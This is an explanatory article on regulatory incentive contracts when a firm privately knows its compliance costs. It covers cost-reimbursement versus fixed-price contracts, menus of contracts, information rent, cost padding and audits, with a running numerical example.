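# Regulatory incentive contracts when a firm's compliance costs are private information

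## What is the regulator paying for, and what can it not see?

Under a regulatory incentive contract, a public authority pays a firm for work that the public wants and ties the payment, to varying degrees, to the work's actual cost. Economists developed the theory for water mains, railways, power lines and telephone networks, and for government purchasing in general. In all of these, the firm's managers have a fair idea of what the job has to cost and know how hard they are trying to reduce that cost. The authority sees the accounts but knows neither of these things. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, call such a firm an "informational monopoly" because it profits from what it alone knows, apart from any advantage of size.

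Safety work has the same structure. When a chemical plant fits better shut-off valves, or a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) tests a model before release, it spends its own money on something that mostly benefits other people. A regulator that offers to pay for this work will find it hard to tell how much the work needed to cost.

On 30 April 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that makes fixed-price contracts, in which the government pays a set sum and the firm keeps whatever it does not spend, the default for US federal purchasing. According to the National Law Review's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting* (2026), an official who wants to repay a contractor's costs instead must justify this in writing. Large contracts of that kind also need the agency head's approval,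 except in emergencies and for some research and development. FedScoop's *Trump orders big change to federal contracting structures* (2026) cites the order's figure of roughly $120 billion committed to cost-reimbursement contracts in fiscal 2024. The order criticizes these contracts for giving firms little reason to control costs, and economic theory supports that criticism. In theory, though, fixed prices can also give a firm large profits just because its costs happen to be low.

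### Why pay for safety at all?

The regulator could instead order the work and let the firm bear the cost, as much safety regulation does. Such an unfunded order is equivalent to a fixed-price contract with a price of zero. Its large advantage is that the firm keeps every dollar it saves, so it has every reason to comply cheaply.

In the standard model, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) describes as background to that year's economics prize, a manager who dislikes the regulator's terms exits the industry and produces nothing. That may be acceptable if the firm is one of forty, but not if it is the only water company in the region. A regulator that wants both the water and the safety work therefore has to ensure that the firm can cover its costs. Often the regulator also controls the firm's prices, and then some form of payment is hard to avoid, whether from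 taxpayers or through customers' bills. Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, notes that full repayment of costs is called "cost plus" when taxpayers pay and "rate of return" when customers do.

If courts make a firm compensate its victims, it has a reason to prevent accidents even when no regulator orders or pays it to. But a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and the law may cap its liability lower still. This limited liability weakens the firm's incentive to take precautions where the possible harm is large. Suppose a firm with assets of $50 million runs a plant where an accident would do $500 million of harm, and extra precautions costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precautions would prevent $5 million a year of expected harm but save the firm only $0.5 million, so it would not take them voluntarily.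 *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly* (Hiriart and Thomas, 2015) studies a monopoly that can do substantial damage to third parties and that limited liability protects from paying for all of it.

Paying a firm to comply is not necessarily better than ordering it to. An order costs the treasury nothing, whereas each dollar raised in tax costs taxpayers more than a dollar, because taxes discourage productive effort and people go out of their way to avoid them. Economists call the extra loss per dollar the cost of public funds, written λ. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) cites Jean-Jacques Laffont's suggestion that λ is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones. At 0.3, a payment of $100 million leaves taxpayers $130 million worse off. The case for paying is therefore strongest where an order would drive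 out a firm that the public needs, or where the regulator wants more than it can practically command, and even there the size of the payment matters.

Some economists arrive at the same concern while ignoring the cost of taxation. They assume instead that the regulator values a dollar for consumers more than a dollar of profit, perhaps because shareholders are richer or live elsewhere. Armstrong and Sappington find that the two approaches lead to similar qualitative conclusions, so the results below do not depend on taxpayers being the ones who pay.

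### Spending, compliance or results

A regulator that has decided to pay must still decide what it is buying.

The regulator could pay for the firm's spending on safety. The firm submits its bills, auditors check them, and the regulator repays them. This works even when nobody can yet describe the finished job, which is why governments rely on it for research. It requires good accounts. Under Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US federal purchasing, officials must make sure that a contractor's accounting system can supply the necessary cost data before they agree to anything other than a firm fixed price. The weakness is that spending is an input, so a firm can be repaid $20 million in genuine bills for a safety department whose advice the plant managers ignore.

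When a regulator pays for verified compliance, it writes a standard, an inspector checks the finished work against it, and payment depends on the inspector's finding. The firm then gets nothing for expensive work that fails the inspection. This approach requires a well-written standard. The same FAR rules recommend firm fixed prices where the buyer has "reasonably definite functional or detailed specifications", but much safety work has no such specifications. An inspector can also check only what the standard mentions, which might include whether the alarm sounds but not how closely the night shift watches the gauges.

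The regulator could instead pay for results, with a bonus for every year without a serious accident. This would reward what the public cares about, and the regulator would not need to know how the firm achieves it. But serious accidents are rare even at badly run plants. With the chances used above, the careless plant has no accident in 98 years out of 100 and the careful plant in 99 out of 100, so one accident-free year is weak evidence of which plant it is.

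The classic models of cost regulation combine the first two. The regulator buys a finished job, which it can verify, and uses the firm's spending as evidence for deciding how much to pay. Much of what follows depends on how good that evidence is.

### What the firm knows and what it does

Tirole describes two gaps in the regulator's knowledge. Firms know more than the regulator about their circumstances, such as their technology and the price of their inputs, and they take actions that the regulator cannot observe. The first gap leads to adverse selection and the second to moral hazard. Both terms come from insurance, where people who know they are bad risks are the keenest to buy a policy, and policyholders take fewer precautions. Many economists prefer the plainer terms "hidden information" and "hidden action".

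In the cost models, the hidden information is the firm's type, which is its cost of doing the job before it makes any effort to save money. The managers know whether their plant is new and needs a few extra sensors or is forty years old and needs rewiring, but the regulator doesn't. The main hidden action is cost-saving effort, such as finding cheaper suppliers, redesigning a procedure to need two people instead of three, or refusing a department head the budget she wants.

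The second hidden action is care, which is unobserved safety work that lowers the chance of an accident. For safety, it is more worrying than hidden cost-saving effort. Effort lowers the audited cost, but care usually costs something, and its benefit is an accident that does not happen. Hiriart and Thomas model type, effort and care together. Their regulator sees the production cost but cannot separate type from effort, and does not see the firm's investment in prevention at all.

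The modern theory developed in the 1980s. Under the older approach, regulators let a utility charge enough to earn a set rate of return on its capital. The Academy notes that this gave the firm no real incentive to keep costs down, because prices rose to cover them, and a reason to buy more capital than it needed. In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the best policy for a regulator that does not know the firm's cost. They took that cost as given, so no firm in their model could have done the job more cheaply. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, allowed for waste. Their regulator can audit what the firm spent but cannot tell why the firm spent it.

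In the simple version that the Academy presents, audited cost is

C = β − e

where β is the firm's type and e is its cost-saving effort, measured by the dollars that it takes off the bill. Effort also costs the firm something, ψ(e), and each additional unit costs more than the last. This second cost does not appear in the accounts. It stands for the managers' time, the quarrels, the easier life that they gave up, and no auditor can repay it against a receipt.

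Suppose the auditors report a cost of $90 million. The firm might have a type of $110 million and managers who cut costs by $20 million, or a type of $100 million and managers who cut costs by only $10 million. The audit would be accurate and the report identical in either case. The regulator sees only the type minus the effort, so it can't work out either one without knowing the other.

Two further conditions limit what the regulator can do about this. The first is participation. The firm must not expect to lose by accepting the contract, so the payment has to cover both its audited cost and the cost of its effort. Economists usually assume that the regulator makes a single offer, which the firm takes or leaves. Armstrong and Sappington admit that this assumption is for technical convenience rather than realism, and a regulator facing the only firm able to do the work should expect some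 bargaining. The second condition is limited liability, which restricts what the regulator can collect after something has gone wrong. It matters even when the firm is willing to participate, because a firm might willingly sign a contract with a penalty that it could never pay.

### Two pure contracts

A large family of contracts fits one formula. The regulator pays

A + (1 − b)C

where A is a fixed fee and b is the firm's cost share, the fraction of each extra dollar of cost that the firm bears. After it has met its costs and made its effort, the firm has A − bC − ψ(e) left. Economists call b the power of the contract. A high-powered contract rewards the firm strongly for cutting cost, since it keeps most of whatever it saves.

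When b is 0, the firm has a cost-reimbursement contract, under which the regulator repays the audited cost and perhaps adds a set fee. *Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2011), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, describes one common form, in which the parties negotiate the fee at the outset and it does not change with actual cost. According to the same passage, this provides "only a minimum incentive to control costs". When b is 1, the firm has a fixed-price contract. It receives A whatever it spends, so it has the maximum incentive to control costs, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Incentive contracts lie between these two extremes, but both extremes are used in practice. Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort found that French local authorities regulating public transport use only cost-plus and fixed-price contracts.

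The formula also explains why the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) bans contracts that pay cost plus a percentage of cost. Plain reimbursement leaves the firm indifferent to cost, but a percentage fee rewards it for spending more. With a fee of 10 per cent, the regulator pays 1.1 times C, so b equals −0.1 and the firm earns ten cents on every additional dollar it spends.

Officials and economists defend reimbursement on different grounds. In the US rules, the reason is mostly risk. Complex research may cost far more than expected, and a contractor that had to bear the whole overrun might refuse the job, so the government bears the risk instead. This reason doesn't apply in the basic Laffont–Tirole model, where both parties are risk-neutral and care only about averages. Reimbursement is still useful there, for a reason that is easier to see with numbers.

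### A running example

Suppose a regulator wants a firm to carry out a safety programme. All figures are in millions of dollars. The firm's type β is either 100 or 110, with equal probability. The firm knows its type, but the regulator knows only the odds. A real regulator would have to estimate these odds, and the Academy mentions expert opinion and engineering models of what an efficient firm would spend as possible sources. Effort e costs the firm ψ(e) = e²/40.

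The example holds the safety standard fixed and assumes that an inspector can verify whether the firm has met it. Under these strong assumptions, the firm can save money only by doing the same work more cheaply, and every contract yields the same level of safety. The Academy's survey treats quality that the parties can verify and write into a contract as another product, and the cost analysis still holds. The analysis would change if the firm's care were hidden, because a firm paid a fixed price could then save money by taking less care.

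Each unit of effort takes 1 off the bill. Effort e costs the firm e²/40 in total, so the next unit costs about e/20, which reaches 1 when e is 20. Beyond that point, the firm would spend more than a dollar on effort to save a dollar. Efficient effort is therefore 20 for either type. It takes 20 off the bill and costs the firm 20²/40 = 10, for a net gain of 10.

A firm left to itself makes this calculation with its own money. Under a contract with cost share b it keeps only b of each dollar saved, so it stops when e/20 equals b, which gives an effort of 20b. It makes the full 20 under a fixed price and none at all under reimbursement. (In practice managers on reimbursement contracts do not down tools. "None" is best read as no more than they would have done anyway.)

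Suppose the regulator knows everything. If the firm's type is 100, the regulator wants an effort of 20, which lowers the audited cost to 80. It must add 10 to compensate the firm for that effort, so it pays 90. If the type is 110, the same calculation gives a payment of 100. The average payment is 95, and no arrangement that keeps the firm in business can do better. A regulator that knew the type but couldn't observe effort would do just as well, because it could set a fixed price of 90 or 100 and the firm would choose the efficient effort itself. In this example, moral hazard does damage only when combined with adverse selection.

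If the regulator does not know the firm's type, it could ask the firm to report it, then pay 90 to a firm that reports 100 and 100 to a firm that reports 110. Every firm will then report 110 to get the higher payment.

The regulator can fall back on reimbursing the firm's audited cost. The firm then makes no effort, its cost is 100 or 110, and the regulator pays 105 on average. Adding a set fee would raise the payment without changing the effort. Alternatively, the regulator can offer one fixed price. At 90, the low-cost firm accepts and breaks even, but the high-cost firm would lose 10 and refuses. Both types accept only if the price is at least 100. At 100, the high-cost firm breaks even, while the low-cost firm spends 80, puts in effort worth 10 and makes a profit of 10. This is its information rent, the profit that a low-cost firm makes because it could pass for a high-cost one.

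| Arrangement | Type (β) | Effort | Audited cost | Payment | Rent | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed regulator | 100 | 20 | 80 | 90 | 0 | 95 |
| | 110 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 0 | |
| Cost reimbursement | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 105 |
| | 110 | 0 | 110 | 110 | 0 | |
| One fixed price | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| | 110 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 0 | |

Reimbursement pays no rent to either type of firm, but it forgoes the net gain of 10 that efficient effort would have brought with either type. The fixed price induces efficient effort but overpays the low-cost firm by 10, or 5 on average. Both problems come from how the contract shares costs. Under any single contract of this family, the low-cost firm earns 10b more than the high-cost firm, because its bill is 10 lower and it keeps the fraction b of the difference. Raising b therefore increases both effort and the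 rent, a trade-off that Tirole also describes.

The regulator also cannot pay the fixed price and recover the rent later, once the accounts show a cost of 80, because a firm that expected this would make sure its accounts did not show that cost.

The regulator must decide whether to offer enough for the high-cost firm to accept. If it offers 90, only the low-cost firm accepts, so the regulator gets the programme half the time. Raising the offer to 100 brings in the high-cost firm, but the regulator then pays the low-cost firm 10 more than it would have taken. Since the types are equally likely, the high-cost firm's programme in effect costs 110, and the higher offer makes sense only if the programme is worth more than that to the public, as this example assumes.

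The fixed price is cheaper on these figures, at 100 against 105, but in general the better contract depends on how much the types' costs differ compared with how much effort can save. If the high-cost type's cost rises from 110 to 130 and everything else stays the same, reimbursement costs 115 on average. A fixed price that both types accept then has to be 120, which gives the low-cost firm a rent of 30. The regulator pays less by reimbursing, even though it gives up the savings from effort. With these effort costs and equal odds of each type, the two contracts cost the same when the types' costs are 20 apart.

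The choice of contract also depends on whose gains the regulator counts. Wasted effort is a loss to everybody, but rent is a transfer from taxpayers to the firm's owners. Laffont–Tirole accounting counts the owners' gains as fully as anyone else's, so the only loss from rent is the cost of raising the money. Suppose that cost, λ, is 0.3 per unit of tax. With the original types, the fixed price then loses society 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 compared with full information. Reimbursement loses 13, of which 10 is forgone savings and 3 is the cost of raising the extra 10 in tax. The fixed price would remain the better contract until the types were nearly 87 apart. A regulator that puts no value on the firm's profit would switch to reimbursement when they were 20 apart, so two regulators who agree on every fact about the firm could still choose opposite contracts.

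Each regulator also limits itself to one contract for both types of firm, when it could offer a menu of two and let the firm choose.

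## How can a menu of contracts reveal the firm's true costs?

In a menu of contracts, the regulator attaches a condition to each cost the firm might claim. It chooses the conditions so that the firm does no better by lying than by telling the truth, which keeps the firm from always claiming the high cost. The conditions it can use depend on what it can observe. In the earliest model, the regulator never sees the firm's cost, even afterwards, so it can vary only the payment and the amount of work it buys.

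### When the regulator never sees the cost

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied a regulator that wants to maximise a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit. The regulator sets prices and subsidies according to the cost the firm reports. These must not leave the firm with a loss or give it a reason to misreport.

The regulator loses nothing by considering only schemes under which firms tell the truth, a result called the revelation principle. Under any scheme, even one that involves haggling and bluffing, each type of firm responds in the way that suits it best and ends up with some amount of work and some payment. The regulator could work out these outcomes in advance and offer them directly, so that a firm reports its type and gets what that type would have ended up with anyway. No firm would gain by misreporting, because it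 could have got the same result by imitating another type under the original scheme, where it was already doing the best it could. In practice, the regulator posts a list of contracts, one for each type, and the firm reports its type by choosing one. The argument requires the regulator to keep to the list after learning the firm's type.

Suppose the safety programme in the running example consists of installing gas detectors at up to twelve sites. Each site costs 10 to equip if the firm's type is low and 11 if it is high, so ten sites cost 100 or 110. This version leaves out cost-saving effort. The public gains 20.5 from equipping the most dangerous site, and the gain falls by one with each further site, to 11.5 for the tenth and 10.5 for the eleventh. A fully informed regulator would have a low-cost firm equip eleven sites and a high-cost firm equip ten.

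A regulator that has to rely on the firm's own report of its costs might offer 110 for ten sites to any firm that reports a high cost. A low-cost firm could accept that offer, do the work for 100 and keep 10. It will report its low cost truthfully only if doing so also earns it at least 10, so the regulator has to pay it 120 for eleven sites, which cost the firm 110 to equip. The low-cost firm's rent is the cost difference per site multiplied by the number of sites that the *high-cost* firm equips. The regulator cannot change the cost difference, but it chooses how many sites the high-cost firm equips.

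Cutting the high-cost firm's programme from ten sites to nine loses 0.5, because the tenth site is worth 11.5 and costs 11. It also lowers the low-cost firm's rent from 10 to 9. The two types are equally likely, so a regulator that puts no value on the firm's profit will drop the tenth site. It will keep the ninth, which is worth 1.5 more than it costs, because dropping it would save only another 1 in rent. The final menu offers the firm 99 for nine sites or 119 for eleven. The low-cost firm makes 9 either way, and economists assume that an indifferent firm chooses the contract meant for it, in this case eleven sites. The high-cost firm breaks even on nine sites and would lose 2 on eleven.

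In general, the regulator should buy from the high-cost firm as if each unit cost

c_H + [φ/(1 − φ)]·(1 − α)·(c_H − c_L)

where c_H and c_L are the two types' unit costs, φ is the probability of the low-cost type and α is the value that the regulator puts on a dollar of profit, from 0 to 1. Armstrong and Sappington note that economists often call this figure the "virtual cost". In the example it is 12, so the regulator equips only sites worth more than 12. If three firms in four were low-cost, the virtual cost would be 14 and the high-cost firm would equip just seven sites. If the regulator valued a dollar of profit at 60 cents, the virtual cost would be 11.4 and the tenth site would stay in. The low-cost firm equips its full eleven sites in every case. Cutting its programme would save no rent, because the high-cost firm has no wish to imitate it.

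When α is 1, the regulator can offer to pay the firm the full public value of each site it equips and let it decide how many to equip. The firm will then choose the right number, but it will also keep the entire benefit of the programme, so few regulators would accept this arrangement.

Once a firm has chosen the nine-site contract, the regulator knows that the firm's cost is high and that the tenth site is still worth equipping. But the regulator has to leave that site unprotected deliberately, because if it routinely added the site at this stage, low-cost firms would anticipate this and claim high costs too. The calculation also assumes that a site is equally dangerous whichever type of firm runs it. A forty-year-old plant might be both expensive to equip and the most likely to leak, in which case the regulator should cut the firm's programme by less, or not at all.

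Occasionally a firm has no reason to lie about its costs, because its incentive to overstate one cost is offset by its incentive to overstate another. Suppose that equipping a site costs a firm 11, or 10 if it has a central monitoring system, which costs 10.5. The regulator knows these figures but not whether the firm has the system. It offers 110 for ten sites, meant for a firm without the system, or 120.5 for eleven, meant for a firm with it. A firm with the system that chose ten sites would spend 110.5, and a firm without it that chose eleven would spend 121. Either would lose 0.5, so the regulator gets the outcome it would choose if it knew the firm's costs, and gives up no rent. This works only if the system costs between 10 and 11. Armstrong and Sappington, who take the idea from work by Tracy Lewis and Sappington, suggest that a regulator might gain by requiring technologies whose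 fixed costs are high when their running costs are low.

These schemes all need a regulator that can pay the firm, but some regulators can set prices and have no budget for payments. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, reworked the Baron–Myerson model without payments and found conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy. They also found conditions under which the cap should be high enough to keep the firm in business however high its costs turn out to be. When those conditions fail, it can be better to let the firm shut down if its costs are among the highest possible.

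### When the regulator can audit the cost

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator sees the audited cost C = β − e but not the firm's type β or its effort e. Because the regulator can tie payment to cost, it has less need to cut back the work itself, which Armstrong and Sappington describe as the key difference from Baron and Myerson's model. Baron and Myerson's regulator limits rent by buying less from the high-cost firm, whereas Laffont and Tirole's regulator buys the right amount given the firm's actual cost and limits rent by letting the high-cost firm be less efficient than it could be. In Laffont and Tirole's model, then, a regulator with good accounts does not have to leave the tenth site unprotected just to hold down rent.

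In the running example, the standard is fixed and effort e costs the firm e²/40. Suppose the regulator lets the firm choose between a fixed price of 95 and a fee of 52.5 plus half of its audited cost.

The high-cost firm, with a type of 110, needs a fixed price of 100 to break even, so it would lose 5 on the fixed-price contract. Under the half-share contract, it makes an effort of 10, which costs it 2.5. Its audited cost is 100 and the regulator pays 52.5 + 50 = 102.5, so the firm breaks even.

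The low-cost firm, with a type of 100, would break even at a fixed price of 90, so it makes 5 at the offered price of 95. If it took the half-share contract, it would make an effort of 10, report a cost of 90 and receive 97.5, which also leaves it with 5 after the cost of effort. It is therefore indifferent between the two contracts, and raising the fixed price by a few cents would make it choose the fixed price. The regulator pays (95 + 102.5)/2 = 98.75 on average, compared with 100 under a single fixed price and 105 under reimbursement.

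The terms come from a short calculation. Let b be the high-cost firm's share of its cost. The low-cost firm then needs a rent of 10b, which is what it could make on the same contract. The high-cost firm's effort of 20b costs it 10b². The average payment is

½(90 + 10b) + ½(110 − 20b + 10b²) = 100 − 5b + 5b²

and it is lowest when b is one half. At b = 1 both firms take a fixed price of 100. At b = 0 the regulator offers reimbursement or a fixed price of 90, which also costs 100 on average: it pays no rent at all but gets no effort from the high-cost firm. Starting from a fixed price, a small reduction in b costs the regulator very little, because the last unit of effort hardly saves more than it costs the firm, while the rent falls by 10 for each unit of b right from the start.

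Half of this saving comes from cost sharing alone. A single contract that paid both types a fee of 76.875 plus a quarter of cost would lower the average payment to 99.375, which is 0.625 less than under the fixed price. Offering a menu saves the other 0.625.

If the regulator is sure that there are only two types, it can do better still. It could offer a choice between a fixed price of 92.5 and reimbursement plus a fee of 2.5, on condition that audited cost is no more than 100. The high-cost firm needs an effort of 10 to meet the target, and the fee just compensates it for that effort. A low-cost firm that took this contract would meet the target without any effort and collect 2.5, but unlike under the half-share contract, it would earn nothing by cutting its cost further. Its rent is therefore only 2.5, and the average payment falls to 97.5. The target works this well because no firm lies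 between the two types. A firm with a type of 105 would stop at an effort of 5, when its cost reached 100.

### Many types

More realistically, the regulator thinks the firm's type could be anywhere in a range. Let G(β) be the probability that the type is β or lower, and let g(β) be the density, which measures how likely types close to β are. For a firm of type β, the regulator sets an effort e(β), and hence an audited cost β − e(β), and leaves the firm a rent U(β).

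Consider first a firm that is very slightly cheaper than type β, by an amount d. If it claims to be type β, it has to show type β's audited cost, and it can reach that cost with d less effort. It collects the same payment as type β and saves ψ′(e(β))·d in effort, where ψ′ is the cost of the last unit. To keep it honest, the regulator must leave it at least that much more than it leaves type β. The regulator has no reason to leave it more, so as the type rises the rent falls at the rate

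U′(β) = −ψ′(e(β))

The highest-cost type could not imitate anyone more expensive, and the regulator leaves it no rent. Every other type's rent then follows by adding up these small differences from the top of the range down:

U(β) = ∫ ψ′(e(x)) dx, from x = β to the highest type

So a firm's rent depends on how hard the regulator makes all the costlier firms work. Its own effort does not enter.

The last step is to choose the effort. Suppose that the regulator asks for one more unit from types near β. With probability proportional to g(β) the firm is one of these, and society saves 1 − ψ′(e), which is worth (1 + λ) times as much because the money would have come from taxes. But every cheaper type now needs a rent higher by ψ″(e), the rate at which the cost of the last unit rises. The probability of a cheaper type is G(β), and each dollar of rent costs society λ. At the best level of effort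 these balance:

(1 + λ)·(1 − ψ′(e))·g(β) = λ·G(β)·ψ″(e)

Rearranging gives Laffont and Tirole's rule:

ψ′(e) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)]·[G(β)/g(β)]·ψ″(e)

G is 0 for the lowest-cost type because no type has lower costs, so ψ′(e) equals 1. This firm makes the efficient effort, and the contract that induces it to do so is a fixed price. For every other type, G is positive and ψ′(e) is below 1. Since ψ′(e) equals the firm's cost share, the regulator gives these firms a share below 1, which usually falls as their type rises.

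The first step ruled out only small lies. Caillaud and colleagues give two conditions under which that is enough to rule out large ones too. First, types must differ in a consistent direction, and they do here because a lower-cost firm always finds it easier to take another dollar off a given bill. Second, the audited cost that the regulator assigns must rise with type. If the rule would make the assigned cost fall as type rises over part of the range, the regulator has to give a group of neighbouring types the same contract, which economists call bunching.

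Suppose every type between 100 and 110 is equally likely. Then G/g is β − 100, and ψ″ is 1/20. For a regulator that only minimises its payment, the fraction λ/(1 + λ) becomes 1, and the rule gives e = 120 − β. Effort falls from 20 for the lowest-cost firm to 10 for the highest-cost firm, and the cost share falls from 1 to one half. With Laffont–Tirole accounting and λ at 0.3, the highest-cost firm's share would be about 0.88, which is close to a fixed price.

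The payment-minimising regulator's menu contains a contract for every type of firm. Three of these contracts are a fixed price of 97.5, a fee of 76.25 plus a quarter of cost, and a fee of 52.5 plus half of cost. Three types of firm would make the following profits on each.

| Type (β) | Fixed price of 97.5 | 76.25 plus a quarter of cost | 52.5 plus half of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **7.5** | 6.875 | 5 |
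| 105 | 2.5 | **3.125** | 2.5 |
| 110 | −2.5 | −0.625 | **0** |

Each type of firm earns the most from the contract designed for it, shown in bold. The full menu costs 99.17 on average, compared with 100 for a single fixed price and 105 for reimbursement.

With two types, a cost target beat any menu of linear contracts, which pay a fee plus a constant fraction of cost, but this advantage disappears when there is a continuous range of types. The regulator could pay according to one curved schedule, reimbursing audited cost and adding a fee that falls as cost rises, steeply at first and then more gently. Each type would pick the point on the curve that suits it best. The regulator can replace this curve with a menu of linear contracts, made up of all the straight lines tangent to it. Every line lies on or below the curve, so no firm gets a better option than before, and each firm can still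 choose its old point on the line that touches the curve there. The menu therefore produces the same efforts, costs and payments as the curve, which was the best the regulator could do.

Linear contracts also work when chance affects costs. If a storm adds 3 to the cost of the programme, a firm under a strict target of 100 may lose its whole fee. Under a half-share contract, it loses only 1.5, and it gains about as much in a mild year. A firm that cares only about its average profit, as the firms in these models do, therefore behaves under a linear contract exactly as it would without the storms.

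### How much do two contracts lose?

No purchasing office will offer a separate contract for every possible type of firm. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, analyzed a menu with only two options, a fixed price and plain cost reimbursement. According to Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, this menu achieves at least three-quarters of the savings that the best possible menu would achieve compared with reimbursing every firm. Rogerson assumed that all types in the range are equally likely and that the cost of effort rises with the square of effort.

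The example with types from 100 to 110 meets these assumptions. The best menu saves 5.83 compared with reimbursement. The best simple pair has a fixed price of 100, which every type accepts, so no firm uses the reimbursement option. This pair saves 5, or 86 per cent of what the best menu saves.

If types range from 100 to 140 instead, the best fixed price is still 100. Firms with types up to 110 take it and the rest choose reimbursement. The average payment is then 118.75, compared with 120 under reimbursement alone and 118.33 under the best menu. The two-option menu therefore saves 1.25, exactly three-quarters of the 1.67 that the best menu saves, but both savings are small on a bill of 120. When the regulator knows very little about the firm's cost, even the best menu doesn't save much.

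Chu and Sappington dropped the assumption that all types are equally likely. They found that the simple pair does even better when low costs are common, but can do very badly when the range of costs is wide and most firms are near the top of it. A fixed price can get only full effort or none. To bring in a high-cost firm, the regulator has to set the price so high that every lower-cost firm makes a large profit, so it mostly reimburses costs instead. They proposed replacing the fixed price with a single cost-sharing contract and keeping reimbursement as the alternative. Here are some of their results for the share of the attainable gain, converted to the units of the running example.

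| Range of types | Which types are likely | Fixed price or reimbursement | Cost sharing or reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | All equally | 86% | 96% |
| 100 to 140 | All equally | 75% | 89% |
| 100 to 200 | One firm in 16 in the cheaper half | 19% | 80% |

The cost-sharing pair always secures more than 2/e, or about 73 per cent, of the attainable gain for the whole family of distributions considered. The proof does not cover bell-shaped distributions, but the same bound held for them in simulations. Safety work on old plants may well look like the bottom row, with a few firms that can comply cheaply and many that can't. In that case, a regulator would do better to share costs than to insist on a fixed price.

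All these calculations make the demanding assumption that the regulator knows how costly effort is to the firm's managers. If effort costs them e²/20 instead of e²/40, a high-cost firm offered 52.5 plus half of cost would make an effort of only 5 and lose 1.25, so it will refuse the contract. The regulator then has no programme at that firm, whereas plain reimbursement would have kept the firm in.

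Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, studied a buyer that cannot assign probabilities to the firm's possible attitudes to cutting costs, and so judges each menu by the highest average payment it could lead to. By that standard, no menu does better than a choice between one fixed price and cost reimbursement. Other schemes sometimes do equally well in the worst case, but none of them is cheaper for some attitudes without being more expensive for others. This defence of the simple menu is stronger than Rogerson's in one respect, because it doesn't need a formula for the cost of effort. But it assumes that the regulator plans only for the worst case, and a regulator with some experience of the industry might reasonably prefer to plan for the likely cases.

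### Padded costs

The menus above depend on the audited cost being the true cost. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, collected cases where the two differed. In 1989 the US government recovered $200 million from the defence contractor Sundstrand, which had mixed its commercial costs with those it charged to the government. In 1985 a grand jury indicted General Electric over claims that it had inflated time cards on a nuclear warhead project, costing the government at least $800,000. A 1984 Defense Department audit found that contractors had inflated charges for spare parts and tools in more than a third of cases, though the overcharging came to only 6 per cent of the equipment's value. The notorious $436 hammer was so expensive partly because the Pentagon's own accounting rules loaded overheads onto it.

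In Bougheas and Worrall's model, the regulator sees the firm's total cost but cannot tell how much of it is padding, such as a generous expense account, corporate advertising or a bill moved from another project. Padding is worth something to the firm, but less than it costs. A firm with cost share b pays b dollars for each dollar of padding, so it pads until another dollar of padding would be worth only b dollars to it. Under a fixed price, the firm bears the full cost of padding and has no reason to pad.

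The running example carries over almost unchanged. Suppose the true cost is 90 or 100, effort plays no part, and padding of x is worth x − x²/40 to the firm. The regulator offers a fixed price of 95, or 47.5 plus half of audited cost. The high-cost firm takes the half-share contract, pads its bill by 10 and reports 110. It receives 102.5, and since the padding is worth 7.5 to it, it breaks even. The low-cost firm takes the fixed price, doesn't pad and makes 5. The average payment is 98.75, as before. The regulator could eliminate padding by offering everyone a fixed price of 100, but it would pay 1.25 more on average. The best contract therefore allows some padding, and high-cost firms pad more than low-cost ones.

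Bougheas and Worrall conclude that evidence of padding does not by itself show that the firm has broken its contract, if the regulator designed the contract to allow some padding. This is reasonable for comfortable offices and large expense accounts, but harder to accept for false time cards. In the model, wasteful spending and false accounting are equivalent because both raise the audited cost and benefit the firm by less than the increase, but a court would have good reasons to treat them differently.

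They also considered that a firm's type often reflects investment it made before signing a contract. If the regulator could predict that investment, it would offer a fixed price that just covered the firm's remaining costs, and the firm would never recover what it had invested. In their equilibrium, the firm chooses its investment at random so that the regulator can't predict it, and usually invests less than would be efficient. The rent a low-cost firm earns then only repays the investment that made its costs low. If a regulator treats all such rent as a windfall and tries to remove it, there may be fewer low-cost firms.

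### What audits can add

An audit can also test what a firm claims about its type, and it doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the regulator offers a fixed price of 90 to firms that report a type of 100, and 100 to firms that report 110. It sends engineers to every firm that reports 110, and they judge the type correctly six times in ten. The regulator adds 20 to the price if they agree with the firm and takes off 30 if they disagree. An honest high-cost firm gains 20 with probability 0.6 and loses 30 with probability 0.4, which averages zero. A low-cost firm that lies would make 10 from the higher price but lose 10 on average from the inspection, so it has nothing to gain. The regulator pays 95 on average, the same as if it had known each firm's type.

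Armstrong and Sappington show that this works with any informative signal, provided that the firm cares only about its average payoff and the regulator can impose penalties of any size. Either condition may fail. In the example, the honest firm pays the penalty four times in ten, and a cautious firm would refuse that gamble. If the law or the firm's assets limit the penalty to 15, and the bonus is cut to 10 to match, a low-cost firm still gains 5 by lying, so the regulator has to leave it a rent of 5.

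The limit on penalties matters even more when audits are expensive. Without a limit, the regulator could inspect only one claim in a hundred and make the penalties and bonuses a hundred times larger, but with one it has to inspect more often. David Baron and David Besanko worked out the best policy for this case in 1984. As Armstrong and Sappington describe it, the regulator never audits a firm that reports a low cost. If a firm reports a high cost, the regulator audits it with a set probability, which balances the expense of the audit against the value of the information. The regulator has to commit to this policy in advance because, if it works, every firm that reports a high cost is telling the truth, and each audit looks like a waste of money by the time it is due.

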